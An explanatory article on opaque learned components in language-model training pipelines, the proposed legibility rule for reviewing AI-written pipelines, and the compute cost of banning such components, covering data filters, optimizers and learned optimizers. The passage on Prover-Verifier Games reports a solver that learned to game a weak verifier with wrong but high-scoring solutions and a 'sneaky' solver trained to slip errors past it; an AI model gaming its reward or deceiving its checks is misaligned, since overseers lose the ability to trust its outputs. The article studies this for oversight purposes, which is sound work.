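# What opaque learned components add to AI training pipelines, and what banning them would cost

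## Training pipelines, their learned parts, and the idea of a legibility tax

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its abilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training. A training pipeline is all the code, data processing and settings that turn raw data and computing power into such a model. Some of the pipeline's components (replaceable parts such as the data filter) are rules or formulas that an engineer can read from start to finish. Others are themselves trained models, and an engineer can inspect every number in one of these and still not know why it produces a given output.

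A legibility rule would require every component to be understandable to a human reviewer. If pipelines with opaque components produce better models with the same computing power, the rule would give up that improvement, and this loss is the legibility tax. Following one pipeline from the beginning helps show where the tax could arise.

### From web pages to a trained model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, suits the purpose because its makers released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built the models in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

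Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplied 252.6 billion documents. The first round of cleaning used heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules for dropping documents. They included a blocklist of web addresses, limits on length, symbols and internal repetition, and a list of common spam phrases. This stage also used one trained model, a small classifier that picked out the English pages. Together, the rules and the classifier removed 84.6 percent of the documents, leaving about 38.8 billion. Deduplication, which compares strings and needs no trained model, then reduced the number to 9.7 billion.

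Rules of this sort catch junk but are poor at separating good pages from mediocre ones, so the team trained a quality classifier, a model that scores documents so that the best ones can make up more of the training data. Its positive examples were mostly conversations with chatbots, instruction data and plain-language explanations from a web forum; its negative examples were ordinary web text. A second classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics. To screen a separate collection of academic PDFs for privacy, the team used two general-purpose language models from Google's Gemma 3 series to flag personal information and label each document's type. Hand-written rules then determined what to drop based on those labels.

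Ettinger and colleagues then had to choose the data mixture, the share of the training data that comes from each source. They searched for the shares, though an engineer could have picked them by hand. They trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a regression to predict test performance from the shares. They then looked for the mixture with the best predicted performance, subject to a limit on how often any text could repeat. Code made up about 1.5 percent of the available pool and 6.9 percent of the final mixture.

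The next design choice is the architecture, the layout of the network. Engineers chose a transformer, the standard design for language models, for Olmo 3. In three of every four layers, they limited each token (a word or a fragment of one) to drawing on a window of 4,096 tokens. Neural architecture search would instead use a program to try many layouts and score each by how well it performs after training.

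Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of general text. After each batch of text, the program computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. It also computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. *MeqMuon* (2026), a paper on optimizers, writes the gradient as $g_t = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss.

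The optimizer turns the gradient into a change to the weights. The simplest one subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and uses them to give every weight its own step size. Muon treats the gradients of a whole weight matrix together and orthogonalizes the update, which evens out the step across the directions of the matrix. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) identifies the main difference between the two as AdamW rescaling element by element and Muon rescaling at the level of the matrix. Developers often combine them. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes using Muon for most of the network and AdamW for the rest, including the layers that read tokens in and put predictions out. Both optimizers are formulas that fit on a page, which a learned optimizer would replace with a small trained network.

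Compute is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOPs per parameter per token. The larger Olmo model has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, so the rule gives roughly $6 \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 5.5 \times 10^{12}$, or about $10^{24}$ FLOPs.

After pretraining, the Olmo team ran a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then another on long documents. A rule for the order in which a model trains on different material is called a curriculum. People wrote this one, but a trained "teacher" model could instead choose the order as training proceeds.

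Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. The model first imitates worked examples, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the reward can be a few lines of code. No such check exists for a request such as "write a kind letter", so developers usually have people compare answers and train a reward model on the comparisons, a network whose scores serve as the reward. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, lists this among the steps of post-training in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

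Training stages differ greatly in how much compute and time they take. Ettinger and colleagues put the base model's share at over 90 percent of all compute and about 47 of the 56 days it took to train their first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In a pipeline like this one, a filter or an optimizer that makes pretraining more efficient affects nearly all of the compute. A reward model affects a small part of it, though that part would be larger for a developer who devoted more compute to reinforcement learning.

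### Hand-designed, searched and neural components

The Olmo pipeline contains every class of component that matters for a legibility rule. The limit on document length is hand-designed, meaning that a person thought of it and wrote it down. The data mixture is a searched readable artifact, which an automated search found but which is short enough for a person to read. The search used a swarm of small models, but the pipeline needs only the resulting list of percentages. The quality classifier is a runtime neural component, a trained network whose outputs steer training while the pipeline runs. Its weights are as much a part of the pipeline as the code is, and the filter would not work without them.

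Here, "opaque" means that a reviewer can read the code that calls a component, and often how it was trained, but not the reasons for its outputs. For the quality classifier, that code is a few lines that load a file of weights, score each document and sort the documents by score. The list of positive examples suggests that pages resembling a helpful explanation will score well, but the reviewer would have to run the classifier to find out how it scores a legal notice, a poem or a page of dialect.

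Searched artifacts can also look opaque, in a different sense. Nobody can explain from first principles why code should make up 6.9 percent of the mix rather than 5. But the reviewer knows exactly what that number does in the pipeline on every run, and can change it and know what has changed, which seems to be most of what a review needs. How long a formula or program can get before it stops being readable in this sense is a matter of judgement.

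Some components combine hand-written and learned parts. The privacy screen for the PDFs ends in clear, hand-written rules about which types of document to keep, but those rules act on labels that a language model assigned. A reviewer who reads only the rules learns that the pipeline drops private documents, but not which documents the model labeled as private.

### Why a reviewer might want a readable pipeline

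Suppose an AI system has written a pipeline and a person has to approve it. If the filtering step is a list of rules, the person can read the rules and object to any of them. They can't do this with a classifier, which might mark down pages in a minority language, or pages that criticise a certain company, without the code around it looking any different. Nor can they read all the results when there are 9.7 billion documents. A random sample would reveal a crude bias but could well miss a subtle or rare one. The filter's effects then pass into the new model's weights, where they are even harder to find.

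An OpenAI experiment gives this worry some support, although nobody in it was hiding anything. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had one language model solve school mathematics problems while a second, usually much smaller, scored the solutions. In one variant, the solver's only reward was that score. Training eventually pushed the solver towards wrong solutions that scored well, and the team stopped each round when accuracy on the training problems had fallen below 20 percent. Larger scoring models allowed a higher peak accuracy before the decline. The training procedure was the same for large and small scorers, so a reviewer with only the code would have found little in it to predict the difference.

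The collapse in this experiment was easy to notice because the problems had known answers and the researchers tracked accuracy throughout. A developer with a good test would have caught it without any legibility rule. The argument for a rule rests on effects that nobody has thought to test for, and the experiment doesn't measure how common those are.

The same paper also reports a result that counts against the rule. When Kirchner and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a plain program that any reviewer could read and that checked only the final answer, the solver became very accurate. Its solutions also grew longer and began to work through each question in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer. A pipeline can therefore satisfy a legibility rule and still produce a model whose behaviour surprises its makers. The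 rule does ensure that a reviewer can find the cause in the pipeline, which here was a reward based only on correctness.

AI authorship makes the problem more pressing because it changes who understands the pipeline to begin with. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automated research may produce results that are harder for people to understand and errors that are harder for them to notice, and researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. On the other hand, AI systems leave logs and intermediate outputs that may make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's, and automated tools may come to do some of the overseeing. The paper treats all of these as possibilities and proposes metrics to test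 them. If automated tools could reliably explain what a quality classifier rewards, much of the case for banning it would go away.

### The legibility tax

The phrase comes from the same OpenAI experiment, where it had a narrower meaning. Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that others could check, so they trained the small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained the solver in two roles, a "helpful" one that had to convince the verifier of correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that had to slip incorrect ones past it. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions also became easier for human contractors to judge in the 45 seconds they had for each. But these solutions remained less accurate than those of a model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled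 Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60 and 80 percent. Kirchner and colleagues cite Leike's post for the idea, though the post discusses only alignment taxes and does not use the word "legibility".

Applied to pipelines, the legibility tax is the factor by which compute must rise to reach the same result once the rule applies:

$$\text{legibility tax} = \frac{\text{compute needed with readable components only}}{\text{compute needed with any components}}$$

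A legibility tax of 1 means that the rule requires no extra compute, and 1.25 means that an equally good model takes 25% more. For a single banned component, the tax equals the component's compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute that the best readable baseline would need to match a run with the component, divided by the compute that run used.

Here the legibility tax is measured in compute rather than accuracy, and the parts of the training pipeline must be legible, rather than a model's answers. The meaning of "legible" also has to change. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is right, regardless of how the model arrived at it. They treat explainability, which is an account of the reasoning, as a separate property. A data filter's decisions can't be checked against an answer key, so a reviewer of a pipeline needs something closer to explainability,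 which may well be harder to provide.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax, because they had asked one model both to find the answer and to explain it. Kim and Lee instead trained a solver only for correctness, then a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in checkable form. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, the translated solutions 56.9 percent, and their version of the older method 22.3 percent. The evidence is thin in places, because the models were small, nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check, and Kim and Lee concede that the older method may have scored lower because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Still, most of the apparent tax seems to have come from the method used to make solutions legible. Something similar could be true of pipelines. If a developer can use an opaque component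 during research and then reduce what it does to a readable rule, a ban would sacrifice less than the component's full gain.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the older term "alignment tax" as the extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance that comes with making an AI system do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. A legibility tax on pipelines could be one part of the alignment tax. A developer would accept it to be able to review the training process, whether or not the resulting model turned out to be better aligned.

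Leike's post proposes measuring a loss of performance by the extra compute needed to make up for it, so a model that always needs two attempts to match its rival's one has a tax of 100 percent. Leike meant the compute for running a finished model, whereas a legibility rule affects the compute for training one, but the conversion works the same way. He thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch to a cheaper product, and that companies could not take on significant taxes without enforced universal standards. For AI systems used for alignment research and not for commercial products, he thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable. A legibility tax too large for one company to accept voluntarily could therefore be quite bearable under a rule that binds all of its competitors.

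## Measuring a gain as saved compute

Papers on training methods usually report a lower loss, fewer training steps, a shorter run or a slightly higher test score. They seldom report the compute-equivalent gain, which determines the legibility tax on a banned component. Comparing an optimizer with a data filter therefore requires converting their results into compute. The conversion depends on an estimate of how the baseline would have performed with more compute, which is easy to get wrong.

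### The scaling ladder

Hardly anyone can afford to train a full-sized model twice to test one component. Developers instead use a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large models trained with the same recipe, and judge a change by its effect at each size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes one in detail. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token, and its ladder runs from about 300 million active parameters to 6 billion.

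The team starts by training the baseline at every size. It keeps the number of training tokens per active parameter constant, so a model twice as large reads twice as much text and takes about four times the compute. Each model yields a pair of numbers, its training compute $C$ in FLOPs and its loss $L$ on text outside the training data. The team then fits a curve to the pairs:

$$L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

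The constant $c$ is the loss that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict how a text continues. The remainder, $L - c$, is the reducible loss. The positive number $a$ sets its overall size, and the negative exponent $b$ sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

Next, the team trains the changed recipe and records its loss $L$ and its compute $C$. The baseline would reach the same loss at some other compute $C'$, where $L = aC'^{\,b} + c$. Solving for $C'$ and dividing by the compute that the changed run used gives the ratio that Reflection calls compute efficiency:

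$$CE = \frac{C'}{C} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

A value above 1 means the change saves compute. Reflection treats differences under 5 percent in either direction as noise, because runs of the same recipe vary slightly with the random seed and data sample. It accepts a change only if the gain appears reliably across the ladder and the change doesn't harm stability or test results. The team got little useful signal from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters.

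Repeated data can also distort a ladder. Beam's final run goes through some sources several times, whereas a small model on a short run would see each document only once. A very strict filter would then look better on the ladder than in the final run, because the small models would never run short of good documents. Reflection therefore shrinks the pool of data for each size until the number of repeats matches the final run. It also occasionally trains a model at the next size up with many proposed changes combined, because gains measured separately may interact.

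The term "compute-equivalent gain" is older than Beam. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that improve a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They ran no experiments of their own and calculated the same ratio from published benchmark results instead of a fitted loss curve. Often they could give only a lower bound, as when a small model with tools beat one trained with 20 times as much compute.

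Most of the techniques had gains above 5, far larger than a 5 percent noise threshold, but these gains apply to particular tasks. A model that can call a calculator may match a far larger one at arithmetic and be no better at anything else. Loss on broad text is a more general measure, although a gain can still differ between kinds of text. Reflection fits a separate curve for each validation set.

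### What a small fall in loss is worth

Suppose the baseline has a reducible loss of 0.500 at some compute $C$, and a run with a new component ends at 0.490 with the same compute. That is a fall of 2 percent. Because both runs use the same compute, $a$ cancels out:

$$CE = \left(\frac{0.490}{0.500}\right)^{1/b} = 0.98^{1/b}$$

If $b$ is $-0.05$, the power is $-20$ and the gain is about 1.5. If $b$ is $-0.10$, the power is $-10$ and the gain is about 1.2. If the component were banned, the developer would therefore need about 50 percent more compute in the first case and 22 percent more in the second to make up the same difference in loss. When loss falls slowly with compute, matching even a small improvement by training longer or using a larger model takes a lot of extra compute.

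| Fall in reducible loss | Gain if $b = -0.05$ | Gain if $b = -0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 2% | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 2.79 | 1.67 |

A percentage change in loss can refer to the whole loss or only to its reducible part, and the conversion to compute depends on which. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite exponents as low as 0.05 and calculate that a 2 percent change in loss can mean a 40 percent change in compute. (They use a linear approximation; the exact figure is 50 percent.) Their formula has no $c$, so the 2 percent is a share of the whole loss. If half of the loss is irreducible, a 2 percent fall in the whole is a 4 percent fall in the reducible part. A curve with that $c$ and an exponent of $-0.10$ has the same slope at that point as a curve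 with no $c$ and an exponent of $-0.05$. It also gives about the same 50 percent change in compute, since $0.96^{-10}$ is about 1.5.

For small gains, only the slope of the baseline's curve near $C$ matters, and a ladder measures that slope fairly directly. Estimates of large gains are less certain because they may require extrapolating the curve well past the largest baseline run, where the result depends heavily on the fitted $c$.

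Noise between runs can be converted to compute in the same way. Qiu and colleagues estimate that runs with identical settings differ by about 0.1 percent in final loss, which at their exponent is equivalent to about 2 percent of compute.

### Steps, hours and benchmark points

Many optimizer papers count the steps each method needs to reach a target loss. This is simple to measure but leaves out how much work each step takes. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on four sizes of diffusion transformer (a network that generates images or video), from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at the same step for most of training. But AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in fewer hours, because a Muon step takes longer.

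Hours include all of the optimizer's overhead, but they also depend on the hardware and the quality of the code. *DMuon* (2026) compares a simple and an optimized way of running Muon across many GPUs. A full training step took 1.5 to 3 times as long with the simple version as with the optimized one, and the paper reports that the optimized version's step time is within a few percent of AdamW's. Measured in hours, the same formula could therefore be a gain or a serious loss. Compute is the better unit for a legibility tax because engineers can often speed up slow code without changing what a component does, but it needs a separate correction for the component's own arithmetic.

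Benchmark points are even harder to compare. Davidson and colleagues point out that a 5 percent improvement on one test may reflect a greater gain in ability than 5 percent on another. There is also no natural way to combine two points from a better filter with three from a better optimizer.

### Ten optimizers against a well-tuned AdamW

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers with AdamW to test how much of the published gains would remain in a fair comparison. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet few developers of large models had switched. All eleven optimizers are formulas that a person can read, so the results don't measure a legibility tax. They do show how well readable optimizers perform, and a learned optimizer has to beat the best of them to justify its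 opacity.

The models had about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The training text mixed web pages, code and mathematics. The number of training tokens per parameter ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" ratio of about 20, which a 2022 paper found makes the best use of compute.

Most of the effort went into tuning hyperparameters, the numbers an engineer sets before training, such as the learning rate, which scales every step. In six combinations of model size and data, the team varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. The team used the results to identify which hyperparameters needed new values as models or data grew, and retuned those in six more combinations. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, it extrapolated the best values from these twelve combinations.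 To check the extrapolation, it ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the extrapolated values gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

To turn losses into speedups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size $N$, this time as a function of the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\hat{L}_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N$$

They then estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss and divided that by the number of tokens the other optimizer had used. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so this ratio is a compute-equivalent gain, except that it leaves out the compute each optimizer uses to calculate its updates.

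The largest gain from any optimizer was 1.4, and only the smallest models showed it. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, work on whole weight matrices. Their gains were around 1.3 for mid-sized models and only 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Methods that adjust each weight separately averaged less than 1.2. At a fixed model size, the matrix methods' gains grew with more data, and their ranking changed. Muon was best up to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but Soap and Kron, another matrix method, did better at eight times. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio, but this is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in those runs was about a sixth of that size.

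At 1.2 billion parameters, the gain no longer showed up in benchmark scores. With the most training data, the Muon model had a lower loss than the AdamW model but averaged 66.98 percent over ten tests, compared with 67.15 percent for AdamW.

Much of the speedup claimed in older papers came from weak baselines. Several papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that tuning it for a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have shown the same speedup over the untuned baseline. Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, an alternative optimizer.

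*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows the same problem with a schedule that weakens Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the schedule appeared to be worth 1.52 times the compute. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, the figure fell to 1.03. Reflection would treat a gain that small as noise, though the schedule won with all four random seeds Xin tried. The models in this comparison had only 1.9 million active parameters. As the models grew to 15 million, the share of the apparent gain that survived tuning rose from about 10 to 21 percent. But the larger sizes had one seed each, and some of the best settings lay outside the range Xin searched.

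A comparison can also mislead if it stops before training ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and some optimizers benefit from this more than others. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during this phase, so a method that leads halfway through may finish behind. They recommend comparing only finished runs. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* measured AdamW's lead in hours at intermediate losses, so the same caution applies to that result.

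### Does Muon's advantage last?

If a gain falls from 1.4 to 1.1 over a tenfold increase in size, it may disappear at the scale of a commercial model. Several later papers dispute the decline. Qiu and colleagues tested nearly the same range of sizes, 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found a steady gain of about 1.4 for Muon, Soap and Shampoo, an older matrix method. They tuned every optimizer on the smallest model and used scaling rules for the larger ones. These rules adjusted each layer's learning rate to its dimensions and made weight decay inversely proportional to the model's width. Without them, the advantage over AdamW shrank quickly. With a cruder rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

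This may explain the disagreement. Wen and colleagues concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters they ran a full search to check their extrapolated settings for AdamW but not for Muon. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay mattered about as much as the learning rate. Muon may therefore have run with poor settings at the size where its advantage seemed to vanish. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including their data and batch sizes, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

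Three members of the first benchmark's team have since arrived at a similar view with their own remedy. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured a gain of only about 10 percent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. They then replaced weight decay with a rule they call Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed:

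$$W_{t+1} = R \cdot \text{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta_t R \cdot \text{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

Here $W_t$ is the matrix at step $t$, $u_t$ is the update that Muon or Adam proposes, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $R$ is the matrix's initial size. "Normalize" rescales a matrix to size 1. Each update therefore turns the matrix by a controlled amount without changing its size. With this rule, Muon's gain over AdamW was 20 to 30 percent at 1.2 billion parameters, and it increased with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But the team chose the settings for both runs by hand, and it had warned about this kind of comparison in its earlier paper.

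The sequel also shows that counting steps can overstate a gain. On a public benchmark with a fixed model and dataset, AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss that Muon reached in 3,325, a ratio of 1.7. The Muon entry is labeled "tuned", while the AdamW entry is a single run.

Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) make the largest recent claim in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*. They also fix the size of each matrix, but let the optimizer learn separate scales for its rows and columns. On large mixture-of-experts models, which like Beam use only part of their parameters for each token, they report reaching AdamW's loss with about half the compute. In their smaller experiments, they tuned the learning rate for each method but left weight decay at 0.1 for AdamW and ordinary Muon, which can inflate a gain. The factor of two therefore needs confirmation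 from a team that tunes both learning rate and weight decay.

Developers' choice of optimizer gives only indirect evidence. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 trained with Muon. They probably would not have done so if they expected it to perform worse than AdamW at scale. Reflection, however, trained Beam with AdamC, a variant of Adam.

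A gain of 1.2 to 1.4 at around a billion parameters seems more likely than 1.1, provided that the settings scale properly. The gain at a hundred times that size is less clear. Every method in this dispute is readable, so the size of these gains directly affects the legibility tax. If Muon beats AdamW by a factor of 1.3, banning a learned optimizer that does the same would not increase the compute needed for training.

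### Running costs and meta-training

The gains reported so far for Muon do not subtract the compute that Muon itself adds. Wen and colleagues compared tokens, and Qiu and colleagues counted the model's FLOPs but not the optimizer's. If a component increases the compute of each run by a fraction $r$, a measured gain of $g$ shrinks to $g/(1+r)$. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good code keeps the overhead of matrix methods under 10 percent. At 10 percent, a gain of 1.4 would shrink to 1.27 and a gain of 1.1 would disappear.

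The overhead also varies. Muon approximately orthogonalizes its updates by applying a series of polynomials to a matrix, and each one takes time. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* examines whether very large models need ten polynomials, the number used in DeepSeek-V4, or only five. Data filters also use compute as they run, since a classifier must read the documents it rejects as well as those it keeps.

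A learned component also has a cost before anyone uses it. Meta-training, which trains a component by how well other models learn when they use it, may involve a great many small training runs. Let $M$ be the compute for meta-training, and suppose that a developer then uses the component in $n$ runs of compute $C$ each, where $C$ includes the running cost. The baseline would need $gC$ for each of those runs. Dividing the baseline's total by the full cost of the learned route gives the amortized gain:

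$$g_n = \frac{n\,gC}{nC + M} = \frac{g}{1 + M/(nC)}$$

The component pays for itself once $g_n$ exceeds 1, which requires

$$n > \frac{M}{(g-1)\,C}$$

A component with a measured gain of 1.25 might need as much compute for meta-training as ten ordinary runs. After ten uses, its amortized gain would be 0.63, so the developer would have used less compute with the baseline. It would break even at 40 uses, and its amortized gain would reach 1.24 after 1,000. If the measured gain were 1.05 instead, breaking even would take 200 uses.

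Davidson and colleagues listed one-time compute separately from ongoing compute. For the techniques they studied, the one-time compute was typically less than 1 percent of the original training compute, too little to change the result even if the technique was used only once. Meta-training can take enough compute to change the result, as with VeLO, a learned optimizer from Google. A fair calculation would also count the one-time compute behind the readable baseline, above all the hyperparameter searches that made AdamW so much faster in Wen and colleagues' tests.

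Whether $M$ belongs in the legibility tax depends on whether the developer has already trained the component when the rule takes effect. A developer who hasn't would save $M$ by complying, and so loses at most the amortized gain. A developer who has can't recover $M$, so a ban takes away the full $g$ on every later run. The same rule can therefore set back a company that has already trained the component much more than a newcomer.

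If $C$ is large enough, $M/(nC)$ is negligible even for one use. A compute-intensive meta-training phase on small models might therefore be worthwhile for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOPs, but the developer would be relying on a value of $g$ from models thousands of times smaller.

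## Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer replaces a formula such as AdamW or Muon with a small trained network. The optimizer affects nearly all of the compute in a pipeline like Olmo's, so a network that trained models much faster than any formula would save more compute than almost any other component could. Banning it would then account for much of the legibility tax.

### From a formula to a network

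Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, start from the general form of an optimizer step, which one can write as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - U(g_t, \ldots; \phi)$$

Here $U$ is the update rule, $\theta_t$ and $g_t$ are the model's weights and gradient, as before, and the dots stand for anything else the training program can measure. In the simplest optimizer, $U$ multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, and $\phi$ is that one number. In a learned optimizer, $U$ is a neural network, and $\phi$ is all of that network's weights. The program applies the same network to each of the model's weights separately, so a network of fixed size can update a model of any size.

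A recent and fairly simple example comes from Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*. For each weight, the program collects the weight's current value, its gradient and three running averages of past gradients. Each average follows the rule

$$m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + (1-\beta) g_t$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, so the three averages cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. The program adds a running average of the squared gradient, and further averages taken over the weight's whole row and column in its matrix. It rescales each kind of input to a typical size of 1, and the network turns the list into a single number, the proposed change.

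AdamW divides its running average of the gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. A network with these inputs could learn something close to this rule. It could also learn a rule that no one designed, such as taking longer steps when the short and long averages agree.

Celo2's network has two hidden layers of eight units, or a few hundred weights in all. An engineer could print the weights on one page but couldn't tell from them why the network takes a long step in one case and a short one in another, so the component is still opaque, though very small.

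Such a network also takes very little compute to run. In one Celo2 test, a language model with 124 million parameters processed about 524,000 tokens per step. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, each step takes about 3 million FLOPs per weight, and the network adds fewer than a thousand. Accordingly, Moudgil and colleagues measured the same training time for Adam and for a version of Celo2 that relies on the network alone. Memory use increases proportionally more. Counting the weight itself, Adam stores three numbers per weight and Celo2 about five. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 32-bit numbers, the difference is about 4 terabytes, spread over many chips.

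### Meta-training without backpropagation

A network with random weights makes useless updates, so it has to learn from examples of training. In the inner loop, it trains a small model for $T$ steps. In the outer loop, a second optimizer adjusts $\phi$ so that the next small model learns faster. Celo2's meta-objective, the quantity that the outer loop minimizes, is the average loss over the run:

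$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ means an average over a collection of training tasks. The optimizer's weights $\phi$ affect the right-hand side only through $\theta_t$, the small model's weights at step $t$.

Metz and colleagues instead used only the loss at the end of the run, because this gave lower final losses. As a result, the loss of a model trained with VeLO can stall, or even rise for a while, before it falls.

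Developers train most neural networks by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to work out how each weight affected the loss. For a learned optimizer, the chain would run through every step of the inner loop, because the model's weights at each step depend on those at the step before. The derivative contains a product with one factor per step. If each factor were 1.01, the product after 2,000 steps would be about 400 million. With factors of 0.99, it would be about two billionths. Real factors are matrices that vary from step to step, and the resulting gradients are usually too noisy to use.

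Evolution strategies avoid the chain altogether. The program adds small random changes $\epsilon_k$ to the optimizer's weights, trains a model with each altered version, and records the meta-objective $J_k$ that each one achieves. Its estimate of the gradient is then

$$\hat{G} = \frac{J_1\epsilon_1 + J_2\epsilon_2 + \cdots + J_n\epsilon_n}{n\,\sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of altered versions and $\sigma$ is the typical size of a change. Changes that led to a high loss get a large weight in the sum, so a step against the estimated gradient moves away from them. The method needs only the score of each run and no derivatives through it. Metz and colleagues add that the estimate averages over many slightly different optimizers. A tiny change in $\phi$ can send a training run down a very different path, and without this smoothing they describe meta-training as often extremely unstable.

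The drawback is that every estimate takes many training runs, and VeLO's developers completed each run before using its score. Moudgil and colleagues used a variant that needs less computation, called persistent evolution strategies, which updates $\phi$ after every 50 steps and then continues the run. The program keeps a running total of the random changes to $\phi$, because the early ones still affect the model's later weights.

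### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

VeLO was an attempt to build one optimizer for every task, with nothing for the user to tune. A tiny network with four units per layer updates each weight, much as in Celo2, but the tiny network's own weights are not fixed. A larger recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, generates new ones for each matrix in the model. The recurrent network receives summary statistics of the matrix, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, so VeLO can set its own learning-rate schedule or respond when the loss starts to diverge. VeLO is much harder to understand than Celo2 because the rule for updating a given weight changes during the run and depends on what the recurrent network has stored.

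To make their learned optimizer general, Metz and colleagues generated a wide variety of small tasks, which included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning) and used around 4,000 TPU-months in all. Moudgil and colleagues estimated that this was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

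The main test was a set of 83 tasks, each small enough to finish in under an hour on one chip. Metz and colleagues trained every model for 10,000 steps with VeLO and counted how many steps Adam would need to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than four times as fast on about half and more than sixteen times as fast on 14 percent.

A fourfold speedup would be a much larger compute-equivalent gain than any reported for Muon, but it was measured against Adam with only the learning rate tuned, in 15 trials. The team also ran NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, with 1,000 combinations of settings per task. VeLO usually beat that too, in a single run with no tuning, which is more impressive than the fourfold speedup. The weakness is that the 83 test tasks resembled the ones VeLO had learned from.

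### An independent test

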